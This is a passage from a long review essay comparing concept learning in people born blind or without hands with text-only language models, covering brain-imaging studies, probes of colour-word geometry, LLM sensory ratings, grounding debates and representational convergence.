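People born without hands provide a similar test for actions. *Artificial limb representation in amputees* describes areas towards the side of the visual cortex that respond more to the sight of hands and arms than to other parts of the body. In 2017 Ella Striem-Amit, Gilles Vannuscorps and Alfonso Caramazza found that people born without hands also have visual areas that respond selectively to hands and tools, which suggests that these areas can develop without the experience of watching one's own hands in use. Ostarek and Bottini add that when people born without hands watch others act, they use a network of brain areas very similar to the one used by people with hands.

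These similarities are less surprising than those for sparkling, since people born without hands see hands all the time. It is harder to tell whether the areas that plan a person's own actions depend on having hands. *Action Observation and Effector Independency* suggests they might. It found that when people with hands watched someone grasp an object with a foot, mouth, elbow or knee, the pathway to the watchers' own hand muscles became more excitable, just as it did when they watched a hand. The brain may have translated every grasp into a hand grasp. If so, an area that seems to represent grasping with any body part could actually represent grasping with the hand.

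People born without hands have no hand movements of their own to translate foot movements into. In 2020 Liu, Vannuscorps, Caramazza and Striem-Amit scanned such people while they reached and grasped with their feet, and compared them with people using their hands. Activity in the primary sensorimotor cortex, which controls and senses movement most directly, depended on the body part used. In some areas involved in planning, activity differed between reaching and grasping in both groups, whichever limb was moving. A later study, also published in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*, came to a similar conclusion about using tools with the feet.

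These planning areas represent grasping abstractly, in the sense that it doesn't matter which limb is used. But they are still part of the motor system, so the result doesn't show that action concepts are independent of movement. It fits Gallese and Lakoff's view, that the motor system itself represents goals, at least as well as it fits theories that place concepts elsewhere. It is also consistent with the foot-related brain activity that Gazzola and colleagues observed in people watching hand actions.

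### Shared content or an inborn layout

When people with different bodies use the same brain area for a concept, it may seem most likely that the area stores abstract content, which people can acquire by sight, touch or conversation. The researchers interpret the precuneus and the left middle temporal gyrus this way. On this reading, a blind and a sighted person use the same area for "sparkling" because they have learned much the same thing about it.

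The areas' locations may also be largely inborn. An infant's brain might already have an area with connections suited to learning about animals, for example. A sighted child would use it to learn about stripes and wings by seeing them, and a blind child would use it to learn about animals from barks, fur and stories. Scans could then show the same area active in both children even if they had learned rather different things.

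Bedny and Saxe (2016), in *Insights into the Origins of Knowledge from the Cognitive Neuroscience of Blindness*, argue against a strong version of this idea, the view that the brain's development is so fixed that experience has little effect. Blindness changes the visual system profoundly, and parts of it even help process language. Since the brain can reorganise so much, they think it significant that concepts change so little. This is a good argument against the view that the whole brain is fixed, but a weaker one against the view that a more limited layout is inborn, because the areas that handle concepts might be less flexible than the visual cortex.

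Evidence from people born without a limb also suggests that the layout is not entirely inborn. *Obtaining and maintaining cortical hand representation* reports that people born with one hand have a diminished representation of the missing hand in the sensorimotor cortex, even in a task designed so that they perform as well as other people. *Deprivation-related and use-dependent plasticity go hand in hand* reports that part of that cortex responds more strongly to movements of the shortened arm. The great majority of people born without a limb feel no phantom limb, as Reilly and Sirigu (2011) point out in *Motor Cortex Representation of the Upper-Limb in Individuals Born without a Hand*. This weakens the suggestion, based on the minority who do, that everyone is born with a complete map of the body. The detailed map of the hand therefore seems to depend on having a hand, although areas that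 represent kinds of action or object develop without one.

The same brain area can also work differently in blind and sighted people. In an earlier version of their paper, *Different neural networks for conceptual retrieval in sighted and blind* (2018), Bottini and colleagues reported that the left middle temporal gyrus was similarly active for action words in both groups, but worked more closely with "visual" areas in blind people. To test whether the groups share content as well as location, researchers could train a program on sighted people's patterns of brain activity and test it on blind people's, after using unrelated words to align the two groups' brains. If the program could tell "glow" from "flash", the groups would probably share some of the content too.

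Colour may be the most useful case for the claim that concepts converge, because blind and sighted people's brains differ. Concepts converge when people sort, relate and explain things in the same way, even if they store their knowledge in different forms. Some blind people learn the same relations between colours as sighted people, those of the ordinary colour wheel, even though their visual cortex doesn't seem to encode them. They learn these relations in a different way and apparently store them in a partly different code.

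Similarities between the brains are harder to interpret as evidence for convergence. If experience alone shaped the areas for animals and actions, their similarity would suggest that very different experiences lead to the same concepts. But if people are born with much of the layout, the similarity may partly reflect shared human biology, and a learner without that biology might organise the same information differently.

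## What language models trained only on text recover of human concepts

A language model trained only on text has no human biology. It learns by predicting the words in a huge collection of writing, and it never receives an image, a sound or a touch. It therefore lacks much more than a person born blind, who can hear and handle things, or a person born without hands, who can watch other people use theirs. If the model's colour words stand in the same relations to one another as people's do, those relations must be recoverable from text, though people may not recover them in the same way. Xu, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *Large language models without grounding recover non-sensorimotor but not sensorimotor features*, estimate that a person would need about 20,000 years to read the text used to train GPT-3.

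Tests from 2026 suggest that language models trained only on text contain a good deal of information about colour, but that this information has only a small effect on how they arrange words overall. When researchers instead ask the models for ratings, the answers match people's closely on some features but poorly on others, especially those concerning the senses and the body.

### Which models make a fair test

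Today's leading models are poor subjects for this question because their developers train them on images as well as text. *Telling Is Not Seeing* (2026) describes a standard test of colour vision in which the viewer puts 15 coloured caps in order of hue. Every leading model in the study ordered them as a person with normal colour vision would. Telling a model to answer as a colour-blind person rarely produced the mistakes that such a person makes. For example, models told to answer as a red-blind person usually gave the order typical of green-blind people. Researchers therefore can't turn a model trained on images into a text-only one by telling it to ignore the images.

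It can also be hard to know what a model learned from. Xu and colleagues count GPT-4 as trained on images, whereas Hauptman and colleagues describe their version as text-only. Developers also adjust many models using feedback from people, most of whom can see. Xu and colleagues doubt that this changes their main results but acknowledge that outsiders cannot check. The cleanest tests use models known to have been trained only on text, which are usually older or smaller.

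### The layout of colour words

One such test appeared in October 2026. Loyola, Marrese-Taylor and Hoyos-Idrobo (2026), in *Probing the Geometry of Color Representations in Multilingual Language Models*, found only a weak match between the arrangement of colour descriptions in five text-only models and the arrangement of the colours themselves. The basic method is easier to follow in an older study, Abdou, Kulmizev and colleagues (2021), in *Can Language Models Encode Perceptual Structure Without Grounding?*

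Abdou and colleagues used CIELAB, a colour space in which the distance between two points corresponds roughly to how different the two colours look. In earlier research, 51 people had named 330 colour samples. The researchers used the average position of the samples that people called "red" as the position of that word, and did the same for the other colour words. They then gave each word to a language model in simple sentences, such as "I have a red skirt", and averaged the vectors that the model produced for the word. This gave each of 18 common colour words one position in colour space and another in the model.

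Next, they calculated how similar the words in each of the 153 possible pairs were, first in colour space and then in the model. This gave two tables of the kind researchers use to compare blind and sighted people. They compared the tables using Kendall's tau, a rank correlation based on how often two word pairs fall in the same order of similarity in both tables.

A model processes text in a series of steps, called layers, and each layer has its own vectors. In their best layers, the models BERT and ELECTRA reached a tau of 0.24 and 0.23. A tau of 0.24 means the tables agree on about 62% of comparisons, compared with 50% by chance. The match was weak but probably real, since it disappeared when the researchers shuffled the colours. It came mostly from broad groups. Violet, for example, was close to purple and pink and far from olive. The order within such groups did not consistently match,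 so this kind of knowledge would group similar colours together but not arrange them into a colour wheel.

Abdou and colleagues also trained a simple formula to predict a sample's position in colour space from the vectors of the words people used for it. The formula explained about three-quarters of the variation in position, beyond what it could explain when the colours were shuffled. Despite the higher figure, this is weaker evidence than the comparison of tables, because the formula could learn where "red" belongs from some red samples and apply this to others. It might succeed with almost any vectors that kept the words distinct, whether or not "red" was close to "orange". Simple counts of neighbouring words did nearly as well (0.70 to 0.72, compared with 0.76 for BERT). In the comparison of tables, fastText, a simple program that gives each word a single fixed vector, reached 0.23, about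 the same as the larger models.

Loyola and colleagues used newer models and thousands of colour descriptions, such as "bright red" and "dull teal". They measured how well the models' vectors for the descriptions matched the positions of the colours. The score is near 0 for random vectors and high when the vectors are the colour positions themselves. In samples of 122 English descriptions, the models' best layers scored between 0.20 and 0.26. These were mostly the earliest layers, and scores fell to between 0.08 and 0.17 by the last layer. The researchers suggest that the later layers specialise in predicting the next word, and that how a colour looks matters little for this task.

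Descriptions that contained a basic colour word such as "red" had peak scores of 0.31 to 0.41, while the others peaked at only 0.07 to 0.10. One of the others was "shark skin", and a vector for that phrase has to reflect a good deal about sharks as well as a shade of grey. A weak match in overall similarity therefore doesn't mean that information about colour is missing. A simple classifier trained on one model's vectors told warm colours from cool ones with 96.7% accuracy. Much of this task may only require recognising words such as "red" and "blue", but the result shows that a program can extract the distinction from the vectors.

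Loyola and colleagues conclude that text-only models learn how people talk about colours rather than how colours look. In the first layer, the arrangements for different languages resembled one another fairly closely, scoring about 0.60 to 0.71 on the same kind of measure. This may be partly because a phrase such as "sky blue" has much the same associations in many languages.

### Connecting a few words to the world

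If a model has the right relations between words, a few examples should be enough to connect the rest of the words to the world. Patel and Pavlick (2022), in *Mapping Language Models to Grounded Conceptual Spaces*, tested this with four versions of GPT-2 and the much larger GPT-3, all trained only on text. They represented directions such as "left" or "northeast" by the position of a single 1 in a grid of zeros, and colours by their amounts of red, green and blue, such as (255, 0, 0) for red. The model received some named examples and then had to name a new grid or colour code. In the harder version, the correct name was not among the examples, so a model might see examples of north and east and have to name south, or see basic colours and shades of red and have to name navy blue.

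The models could have memorised colour codes from the web, where tables of them are common. Patel and Pavlick therefore rotated each world, so that "red" was paired with the code of another colour but the relations between colours stayed the same. In a third version, they assigned the names at random, which destroyed the relations. The table shows how often GPT-3's first answer was correct when the name was not among the examples.

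| | Normal world | Rotated world | Random world |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spatial words ("left", "top") | 28% | 27% | 13% |
| Compass directions | 30% | 29% | 8% |
| Colours | 23% | 21% | 11% |

Rotating the world hardly affected GPT-3's answers, so it must have used the relations between words rather than memorised codes. Its scores were low even with generous scoring, which counted "red" as correct for "deep tuscan red", but there were 367 colour names to choose from. When Patel and Pavlick accepted any of the model's three most probable answers, GPT-3 got 34% of the colours and at least 60% of the directions right. No version of GPT-2 got more than 14% right with its first answer, so model size again made a large difference.

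### Colours, pitches and tastes

Researchers can also ask a model directly how alike two things are, as they do with people. Marjieh, Sucholutsky and colleagues (2023), in *Large language models predict human sensory judgments across six modalities*, put such questions to GPT-3, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Four of the six modalities are aspects of hearing (pitch, loudness, timbre and speech consonants), and the other two are colour and taste. For each kind of stimulus, the model received a description of the task, three examples of human ratings and a new pair to rate from 0 to 1. The researchers averaged ten model ratings for each pair.

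The highest correlations with human judgments were 0.92 for pitch, 0.89 for loudness and colour, 0.57 for consonants, 0.54 for taste and 0.42 for timbre. The figure for consonants is better than it looks, because two halves of the human group correlated with each other at only 0.46. Multidimensional scaling of GPT-4's colour ratings produced the colour wheel. Like people, the models rated notes exactly an octave apart as much more similar than notes slightly closer in frequency.

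These results are much stronger than those for the vectors of colour words, but the task was also easier in one respect. The models received each colour as a code that specifies its red, green and blue components, so they could estimate similarity partly by comparing numbers. A blind person who knows from conversation that orange is close to red has no such code. Textbooks also explain octaves and colour wheels. The pitch and consonant ratings were new, so the models could not have memorised them, but they could have learned the theory behind them.

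Marjieh and colleagues also looked for an effect of training on images. GPT-4's correlation for colour was 0.15 higher than the average of the other two models, but its correlations for pitch and taste were each 0.16 higher. Images should have helped most with colour, so the researchers attribute the improvement to better training on text.

### Rating thousands of words

People know much more about things than how similar their colours are, so Xu and colleagues compared models with people on 18 features of about 4,400 English words. Seven features were general, such as how pleasant a thing is or how easy it is to picture. Six measured how strongly people experience it through each sense, and five measured how much they experience it through actions of a body part, such as the hand and arm. The first prompts produced replies that the models had no body, so the researchers asked about "human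 beings" instead, much as Speed and colleagues had asked blind participants about "people".

GPT-3.5 and Google's PaLM had learned only from text, while the researchers count GPT-4 and Google's Gemini as trained on images too. The next table shows how the ratings from GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 correlated with average human ratings. The figures come from *Does Conceptual Representation Require Embodiment?* (Xu, Peng and colleagues, 2023), an earlier version of the study.

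| Feature | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| General features (median) | 0.64 | 0.77 |
| Ease of picturing | 0.26 | 0.91 |
| Senses and body parts (median) | 0.35 | 0.57 |
| Sight | 0.27 | 0.76 |
| Foot and leg | 0.38 | 0.58 |

In the published version, Xu and colleagues also tested whether a model agreed with individual people less than people agreed with one another. They found no sign of a shortfall in 16 of 28 comparisons for general features, 4 of 24 for the senses and 2 of 20 for body parts. The six such comparisons for the senses and body parts all involved GPT-4. DeepSeek-V3, a later model, performed about as well as GPT-4.

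Xu and colleagues conclude that the match is weakest for body parts, but this depends on the measure. When they compared how each group organised the words, Google's models did equally badly on senses and body parts. Measured in standard deviations, the text-only models were further from ordinary human agreement on the senses. By a rough calculation from the published figures, GPT-3.5 fell short by an average of 1.8 standard deviations for the senses and 1.1 for body parts, and PaLM by 3.9 and 1.7. The shortfall may be smaller for body parts because people themselves agree less about how much a thing involves the torso or the legs.

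The effect of training on images is also uncertain. GPT-4 improved most over GPT-3.5 on the features most closely related to sight. This relationship explained 70% of the variation in GPT-4's improvement, but only 26% in Gemini's improvement over PaLM. The newer models also differed from the older ones in other ways. *Exploring Multimodal Perception in Large Language Models Through Perceptual Strength Ratings* (2025) found that larger models generally give more human-like sensory ratings, so size may account for some of the improvement.

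A fairer comparison is between a text-only model and a version of the same model with added image training. Yang, Wang and colleagues (2025) compared four such pairs in *Does Visual Grounding Enhance the Understanding of Embodied Knowledge*, using 1,400 questions such as how the hue of burgundy differs from red. Image training raised accuracy by an average of only 2.3 percentage points. The largest text-only model in these pairs correctly answered 86% of the questions about hearing, touch, taste and smell, close to the human score of 88%, but only 53% of the visual questions, compared with 85% for people. Models generally did better on questions about colour than on questions about space, such as which way a rotated 7 opens. Later models may score much higher, but the small difference within pairs suggests that image training doesn't automatically improve what a model can do with words.

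Some of the poor ratings may reflect difficulty with the rating task rather than missing knowledge. In *How Does Fine-Tuning Improve Sensorimotor Representations in Large Language Models?* (2026), Wu, Conde and colleagues gave GPT-4o-mini further training on human ratings of 2,358 words. For a separate set of words, the correlation between the model's similarity structure and people's rose from 0.19 to 0.72. Ratings of words like "flower" and "hammer" could hardly teach a model how hundreds of other things look and feel, so the model probably already had much of the relevant knowledge. Even training on Dutch ratings of the senses alone improved the match for English ratings of body parts, from 0.11 to 0.35. But GPT-4o-mini can process images, so the experiment does not show that the knowledge came from text.

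### How the pattern compares with blind people's

The closest human comparison to these ratings comes from the study by Speed and colleagues, in which blind people's ratings matched sighted people's closely for touch and smell but less well for sight (a correlation of 0.55). GPT-3.5's correlation for sight was 0.27. The words and languages differed, so the figures are not directly comparable, but it makes sense that blind people were less accurate only about sight, the sense they lack, and that GPT-3.5, which has no senses, was well below people for every sense.

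Blind people and text-only models also seem to have more information about colour than they use. In the study by Connolly and colleagues, blind people who could name the colours of fruits did not group the fruits by colour. In the models that Loyola and colleagues tested, a classifier could extract colours from the vectors, even though the overall similarities between the vectors hardly reflected colour. The comparison is limited, because a model's vectors don't show how it would sort fruit if asked.

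*The Grounding Gap* (2026) took two experiments in which people had listed the properties of abstract concepts, repeated them with 21 models, and found a large and consistent gap between models and people. It also cites studies in which models' ratings of emotional and sensory features roughly matched people's. With abstract concepts too, a model might therefore rate a feature sensibly when a researcher names it but leave it out of its own list.

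### Do weak motor features conflict with the evidence from people born without hands?

People born without hands and GPT-3.5 both lack experience of moving fingers, but the people recognise clearly visible hand actions as well as anyone, while the model gives poor ratings for movements of the body. The most likely explanation is that the people have watched hands at work all their lives, while the model has only what people write about hands.

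Xu and colleagues offer two explanations for the weak ratings. Writers may rarely describe the movements involved in everyday things, or knowledge of movement may depend more on bodily experience than knowledge of colour does. The evidence from people born without hands fits easily with the first explanation but less well with the second, at least if bodily experience means moving the limb oneself. Xu and colleagues support the second explanation with evidence that damage to the motor cortex impairs the processing of action words, but some patients with such damage, like J.R., still recognise actions normally.

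The tasks also differ. Someone can recognise sewing from a short film without a clear opinion on how much people experience a flower through their arms. For a direct comparison, researchers could ask people born without hands for the same ratings. If their ratings for the hand and arm were ordinary, watching and talking would be enough to acquire this knowledge, and the models' weakness would have to come from something other than a lack of hands. If their ratings were unusual only for the hand and arm, moving one's own hands would seem to contribute to this knowledge.

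GPT-4, which was trained on images as well as text, did better than GPT-3.5 on body parts but matched individual people on only two of the five. The remaining gap is only weak evidence that the models lack something other than sight, because image-trained models learn mostly from still pictures, which show how a hand looks but not how it moves. A model trained on silent video, without ever controlling a body, would be a closer counterpart to a person born without hands.

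### Can text supply meaning?

Sceptics argue that even a perfect match would not show that a text-only model understands its words. In 2020 the linguists Emily Bender and Alexander Koller argued that meaning connects words to something outside language, so a system trained only on the form of language cannot learn it. They imagined a clever octopus that taps an undersea cable between two people on separate islands and learns to imitate one of them. The octopus manages small talk but fails when the other person asks for help making a weapon to fight off a bear, because it doesn't know what the words refer to.

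In 2023, the psychologists Brenden Lake and Gregory Murphy put the objection differently. They argued that word meanings in language models depend too much on patterns in text and too little on how people use words to describe what they see, get what they want and change what others believe. *Language writ large* similarly argues that models completely lack the capacity to connect words to things through sensing and acting. It suggests that their apparent understanding may arise from regularities in human language at a large scale.

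The octopus example was a poor prediction of what a text-trained system can write, since such systems now give sensible answers to many practical questions. But Bender and Koller's main point is about what the words refer to, which good answers alone don't settle. *Symbols and grounding in large language models* replies that researchers still disagree about how much human concepts depend on the senses, so a lack of sensory experience doesn't automatically disqualify a language model as a model of the mind. On this view, the useful question is whether text-only models differ measurably from people or from systems with sensory input. Text-only models' poor sensory ratings are one such difference, though further training may remove much of it.

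Text also carries some sensory information indirectly, because sighted people wrote most of it. Ciaccio and Rinaldi (2025), in *Refining the multimodality of semantic representations*, a commentary on Xu and colleagues' study, point out that this blurs the boundary between learning from language and learning from the senses. A text-only model's success with colour therefore still depends on people having seen colours and written about them.

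Another reply is that if the relations between words mirror the relations between things, connecting the two takes little extra work. *Words That Make Language Models Perceive* (2025) cites evidence that models trained on different kinds of data represent things more similarly as they get larger. However, *Persistent Representational Misalignment Induces Vision-Language Model Failures* (2026) compared the similarities between images with those between their captions, and found a gap about three times as large as the gap between two text models. Some of that gap is expected, since a caption leaves out most of what a picture shows, but it means we can't assume the two sets of relations are the same.

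Patel and Pavlick's rotated-worlds experiment supports both sides. GPT-3 needed only a few examples to apply the relations it had learned between colours to a new set of codes, as the reply predicts. But it did equally well when "red" was paired with the wrong code, so the relations alone could not have determined which colour "red" names.

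## How far the human cases carry over to artificial learners

Blind people learn colour words without seeing colours, and so do text-only models. It is tempting to argue from one to the other:

1. People born blind cannot see.
2. They still acquire roughly the same concepts of colour as sighted people.
3. So a learner can acquire these concepts without sight.
4. A text-only model cannot see either.
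5. So a text-only model can acquire these concepts too.

The first and fourth steps are true. The second is true of only some knowledge. Many blind people know which colours are alike and why things have colours, but they often don't know the colour of a particular animal or fruit. The third follows for whatever blind people know. The fifth does not follow, because the model lacks much more than sight. People can learn to cook without a sense of smell, but that doesn't mean they could learn from recipes alone, without tasting or touching food.

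Researchers who mention blind people when writing about AI mostly don't make the full argument. *Analyzing the Roles of Language and Vision in Learning from Limited Data* (2024) comes closest. It takes blind people's grasp of visual concepts as a sign that verbal descriptions might be enough to build accurate representations of images. Abdou and colleagues cite blind people's knowledge of colour only to counter the old view, which they trace to Locke and Hume, that blind people could not have any coherent knowledge of it. Yang and colleagues found that BERT, a text-only model, scored 72% on one test of sensory contrasts, higher than any model trained on images. They compare this with what blind people learn from language, but add that blind people can also touch and hear, and still have trouble with colour.

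*A Hierarchical Energy-Based Model for Multimodal Cognition* (2026) argues that grounding, the connection of words to the world, need not come through vision, because blind children's language develops mostly as usual. In the model it proposes, a central hub combines whatever the available senses supply, and a blind child still has hearing, touch and the company of other people. On this reading, blind children show that other senses can replace vision, but an artificial learner with no senses can't make that substitution.

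The human cases are more useful for answering an objection. As Sean Trott explains in *Humans, LLMs, and the symbol grounding problem (pt. 2)*, if humanlike understanding of language depends on bodily experience, most models trained only on text cannot have it. Evidence from blind people refutes the version of this objection in which understanding each word requires experience through the corresponding sense, but it leaves open whether a learner needs some experience of the world to get started.

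### What else blind people have

The table compares what each kind of learner has to work with.

| | Born blind | Born without hands | Text-only model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sight | No | Yes | No |
| Hearing | Yes | Yes | No |
| Touch and movement | Yes | Yes, with feet, mouth or short limbs | No |
| Human brain and bodily needs | Yes | Yes | No |
| Talk about things at hand | Yes | Yes | No |
| Amount of language | One lifetime | One lifetime | Hundreds of lifetimes |

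Every row of the table except the last gives people an advantage over the model. The largest advantage is probably their other senses. A blind child learns about space, shape and weight by handling things, and also learns what happens when something falls or breaks. The other senses can even pick up some of what the missing one would have. Campbell and colleagues describe a study in which deaf signers felt sounds as vibrations and could describe 95% of them.

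The cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad explains in *Language writ large* why some direct experience might be essential. He imagines a castaway on an island where the only food is mushrooms, some of them poisonous. Alone, the castaway has to learn by trial and error which ones are safe. A companion who already knows could explain, but only if the castaway knows what the companion's words refer to. Harnad calls learning by trial and error direct grounding and learning from an explanation indirect grounding. He estimates that about a thousand words would be enough to define all the others in a dictionary, though he doubts that children start from exactly such a set.

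A blind person who is told that flamingos are pink birds with long legs and curved necks knows legs and necks by touch, and lacks direct experience only of pink. A text-only model has no direct experience of anything in the sentence, which is a good reason not to infer its abilities from the blind person's. But Harnad's condition may be too strict, because many blind people learn which colours pink resembles even though nobody can define it in terms of things they have perceived.

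Blind and sighted people may have similar concepts partly because they were born with similar brains, which makes their agreement harder to interpret. The brain can also adapt to blindness. Ostarek and Bottini cite evidence that blind people may understand grammatically difficult sentences better than sighted people do. This may be because their visual cortex helps to process language, or because they depend on language more. In either case, blindness does more than remove one source of information.

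People also have reasons to learn some differences, such as needing to choose clothes that match. A model has no such needs, but the people who wrote its training text did, and those needs influenced what they chose to write about.

Conversation gives a learner more than the same words on a page. A blind child can hold an object while someone talks about it, ask a question and be corrected. Developers who train models on people's feedback provide a little of this correction, but the model has no object to hold. Timing also matters. In their pooled analysis, Campbell and colleagues found that children with access to language from birth had about six times the odds of saying the tested words as children of the same age who gained access later.

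The model's one advantage is that it has more text to learn from. Hauptman and colleagues report that GPT-4 gives "brown" for aardvarks and "pink" for axolotls, whereas in earlier research only half of the blind participants said polar bears are white. A model can therefore answer more colour questions correctly than a blind person, even if it learns much less from each sentence.

The argument from blindness is most convincing for the relations between colours. Blind people must have learned these from language, and a model could find the same information in text. But blind people interpret that language using a good understanding of surfaces, objects and other people. Direct tests of models are therefore better evidence of what text alone can teach.

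People born without hands tell us even less about text-only models, because these people can both see and act. A better comparison would be a robot with cameras and a gripper that works differently from a hand. If such a robot watched people a great deal, the human cases would be a reason to expect it could learn to recognise hand actions it could not copy.

### Helen Keller and the narrow channel

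Deafblind people come closer than other blind people to receiving language through a single narrow channel. The best-known is the American writer Helen Keller, who lost her sight and hearing to an illness at 19 months. Her teacher, Anne Sullivan, spelled words into her hand. Keller understood that words name things when Sullivan spelled "water" into one of her hands while water from a pump ran over the other. *Metric-Topology Factorization* (2026), a theoretical paper about the brain, attributes this breakthrough to Sullivan's careful timing and repetition, which linked the feeling of water to the spelled word.

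This is an interpretation of a famous story, not an experimental result. But if the story is broadly right, it favours Harnad, who argues that Keller learned her first words through touch and movement and could then learn the rest from other words. The philosopher David Chalmers disagrees with Harnad about whether thought requires the senses, but he too points out, in *Does Thought Require Sensory Grounding?* (2024), that Keller could touch, smell, taste and feel her own body, and that she was not born deaf or blind. A closer human parallel to a text-only model would be someone who felt words spelled into their hand but never felt the things the words named, such as water.

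People born deafblind would be a better test than Keller, because they have no early memories of sight or sound. But there are few of them, and many have other disabilities that could also affect their concepts. They can also usually feel and move, so their success would not show that language alone is enough.

### Whether thought needs senses at all

Chalmers asks whether any possible being could think without ever having been able to sense, and he calls such a being a "pure thinker". His main argument does not depend on human cases. He thinks that a person born with no working senses would very probably never learn to think.

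In the eleventh century, the philosopher Avicenna described a man created fully formed in mid-air, with his eyes covered and his limbs apart so that they could not touch. Avicenna held that this man would still know that he existed. The man has senses but isn't using them, so he is not quite a pure thinker, which would have no senses at all. Chalmers therefore asks us to imagine an AI system that has no senses or mental imagery but thinks about arithmetic and proves that there are infinitely many prime numbers.

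Chalmers argues that a system that thinks without senses is conceivable, and that what is conceivable is possible unless there is a particular reason it is not. He considers several possible reasons. One is the theory that all concepts consist partly of sensory experience. Chalmers finds this plausible for "red" but not for "two", and notes that even Barsalou, who defends such a theory for people, allows that AI systems might have concepts without a sensory basis. Another is the theory that all thinking involves the body or action, which Chalmers also finds plausible only for some kinds of thought.

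Someone who believes that symbols have no meaning without contact with the world can reject the first step, because on that view Chalmers has imagined only a machine that manipulates symbols, not one that thinks. Chalmers accepts that his arguments are brief and far from conclusive. He doesn't claim that language models think, only that a lack of senses would not by itself prevent them from thinking.

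Chalmers accepts that a pure thinker's concepts would have gaps. It could not fully grasp "red", "painful" or "loud", or bodily actions such as dancing. It might understand "red" as Mary does in the thought experiment about her. Mary is a scientist who knows every physical fact about colour but has spent her life in a black-and-white room. Chalmers expects pure thinkers to know mainly about structure, meaning how things relate to one another. This resembles what many blind people know about colour.

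Chalmers thinks that a pure thinker could think about much more if it could also exchange text with people. By reading about Barack Obama, for example, it could come to think about him, because other speakers' use of the name traces back to him. This suggests an answer to the problem raised by Patel and Pavlick's rotated colours, where the relations between colour words didn't settle which colour "red" names. A blind person's "red" refers to red because other people use the word for things they can see. If a model's words can refer to anything, its "red" could refer to red in the same way.

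The critics' objections go beyond reference. In *Word meaning in minds and machines*, an early version of the critique mentioned in the previous section, Lake and Murphy (2020) accept that text-trained models capture fairly well which words people find similar, but argue that the models of the time fell short in many other respects, such as combining concepts in new ways. If they are right, similarity ratings, which make up much of the evidence about both blind people and models, measure only part of what it is to know a word.

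At a debate at the NYU Center for Mind, Brain and Consciousness, Lake, Jacob Browning and the AI researcher Yann LeCun argued that language models need sensory grounding to think and understand. Chalmers argued that they do not, alongside Ellie Pavlick and Gary Lupyan, who have both studied how much colour knowledge text contains.

Ma and Narayanan (2026) take a position between the two in *Intelligence Requires Grounding But Not Embodiment*. They argue that intelligence needs a consistent link between symbols and some external reality, which could be digital. In their view, a system can predict text without this link, but it must act and observe the results to understand causes. Blind people and people born without hands do this constantly. A model that runs programs and uses websites does it to some extent, but a model that only predicts text does not.

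Ma and Narayanan concede that a body may be necessary for physical intuition, but say that intelligence doesn't require such intuition. That claim depends largely on how they define intelligence. A system could be intelligent by their definition and still have a poor concept of pouring or slicing, and the question here is whether its concepts would match ours.

### Learning concepts from others or discovering them

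Even if a text-only model matched people on every test, it would have learned from text written mostly by people with eyes and hands, who already had concepts of colour, glancing and slicing. Blind people learn from such people too. *Identifying and interpreting non-aligned human conceptual representations using language modeling* (2024) mentions the suggestion that blind and sighted people have similar concepts because they hear similar language. If so, their agreement shows how well language passes concepts on, but not that a blind community on its own, or a machine without human text, would form the same ones.

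The difference matters for the natural abstraction hypothesis, which the AI safety researcher John Wentworth has developed. It starts from the fact that most details of a thing make no difference to anything far away. Predicting a gas's pressure, for example, requires its temperature, volume and quantity, but not the position of every molecule. According to the hypothesis, there are a limited number of useful summaries like temperature and volume, a wide range of learners would discover them, and most everyday human concepts are among them. If this is true, an AI system would probably have concepts close to many of ours, which could make it easier to specify what we want from it.

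Colour is a bad test of this hypothesis, although the agreement between blind and sighted people may look like evidence for it. Visible light varies continuously in wavelength, from about 380 to 750 nanometres. Harnad notes that people everywhere see a bigger difference between a green and a blue than between two greens whose wavelengths are equally far apart. He attributes this to inborn detectors. The colour wheel also places red near violet, though they are at opposite ends of the visible spectrum. A learner with different eyes would have little reason to divide light up this way. Blind people or models that reproduce the wheel have learned a fact about human vision that they could hardly have discovered without other people.

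Colour is therefore a strict test of whether a learner needs the relevant sense, but a poor test of whether any learner would arrive at the same concept. Knowledge of hand positions is a more promising test of the second question. P.M., the woman born without arms, took longer to judge hands in awkward positions, as people with hands do. People rarely discuss how awkward such positions are, so she probably learned this by watching, while others can also learn it by moving. Two kinds of experience seem to have led to similar knowledge without much help from language. But P.M. had a human brain, and C.L., who also had no arms, did not see arm movements in the usual way.

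Before she turned to blindness, Gleitman studied deaf children who could see but had no access to spoken language. Any concepts they shared with hearing children could not have come from speech, though they could have come from watching other people or from a shared biology. No human case removes all these influences at once.

### Whether AI models converge with one another

Models have no human biology, so researchers have looked for convergence among them. Huh and colleagues proposed the Platonic representation hypothesis in 2024. *Brain-Language Model Alignment* (2025) explains it as the claim that images, text and sounds are partial views of one underlying reality, and that models' internal representations become more alike as the models improve because they all approach the structure of that reality. A test might compare an image model's vectors for a set of photographs with a text model's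 vectors for the captions. If the image model places photographs of a lemon and a canary close together, the text model should place their captions close together too.

*Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) found that much of the apparent convergence came from the way it was measured. Several common measures give higher scores to models with longer vectors, even if the models are unrelated. The score these measures give by chance grows roughly with d/n, where d is the length of the vectors and n is the number of items compared. Researchers also often compare every layer of one model with every layer of the other and report the best match. Two 12-layer models have 144 pairs of layers that could match by chance, and two 48-layer models have 2,304.

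To correct for this, Gröger and colleagues shuffled the items so that each photograph was paired with the wrong caption, and recalculated the score many times. They counted a real score only if it was higher than nearly all the shuffled ones. When the real score was the highest across all layers, they also took the highest score from each shuffle.

After this correction, the trend towards greater similarity in larger models largely disappeared for measures of overall structure. It remained for a measure of shared neighbours, which counts how many of the k items closest to each item in one model are also among the k closest in the other. This measure is less prone to inflation because, with n items, unrelated models share only k/(n − 1) of their neighbours on average, or 1% if k is 10 and n is 1,001. But even among close neighbours, the distances did not match across models. Gröger and colleagues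 therefore propose that models converge only on which things are near each other.

Even this limited agreement could be important for colours. If two learners agree that orange lies between red and yellow, yellow between orange and green, and so on round the circle, both have the order of the colour wheel, even if they disagree about whether orange is closer to red or to yellow.

Other researchers also think the original claim is too strong for its evidence. In *From Plato to Aristotle*, Shi, Han and colleagues (2026) rank kinds of agreement from weak to strong. They place the convergence that Huh and colleagues claimed at the top, but that group's evidence near the bottom. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) adds that the measures differ in what they compare as well as in scale, so it isn't clear why some show convergence and others do not.

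*The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) objects on philosophical grounds that similar internal structures are not enough to show that models represent the same reality. It suggests, more modestly, that models converge on the structure of whatever process generates their data. For text, that process includes the people who wrote it. Two language models may therefore have similar internal structures because both have learned how people describe the world.

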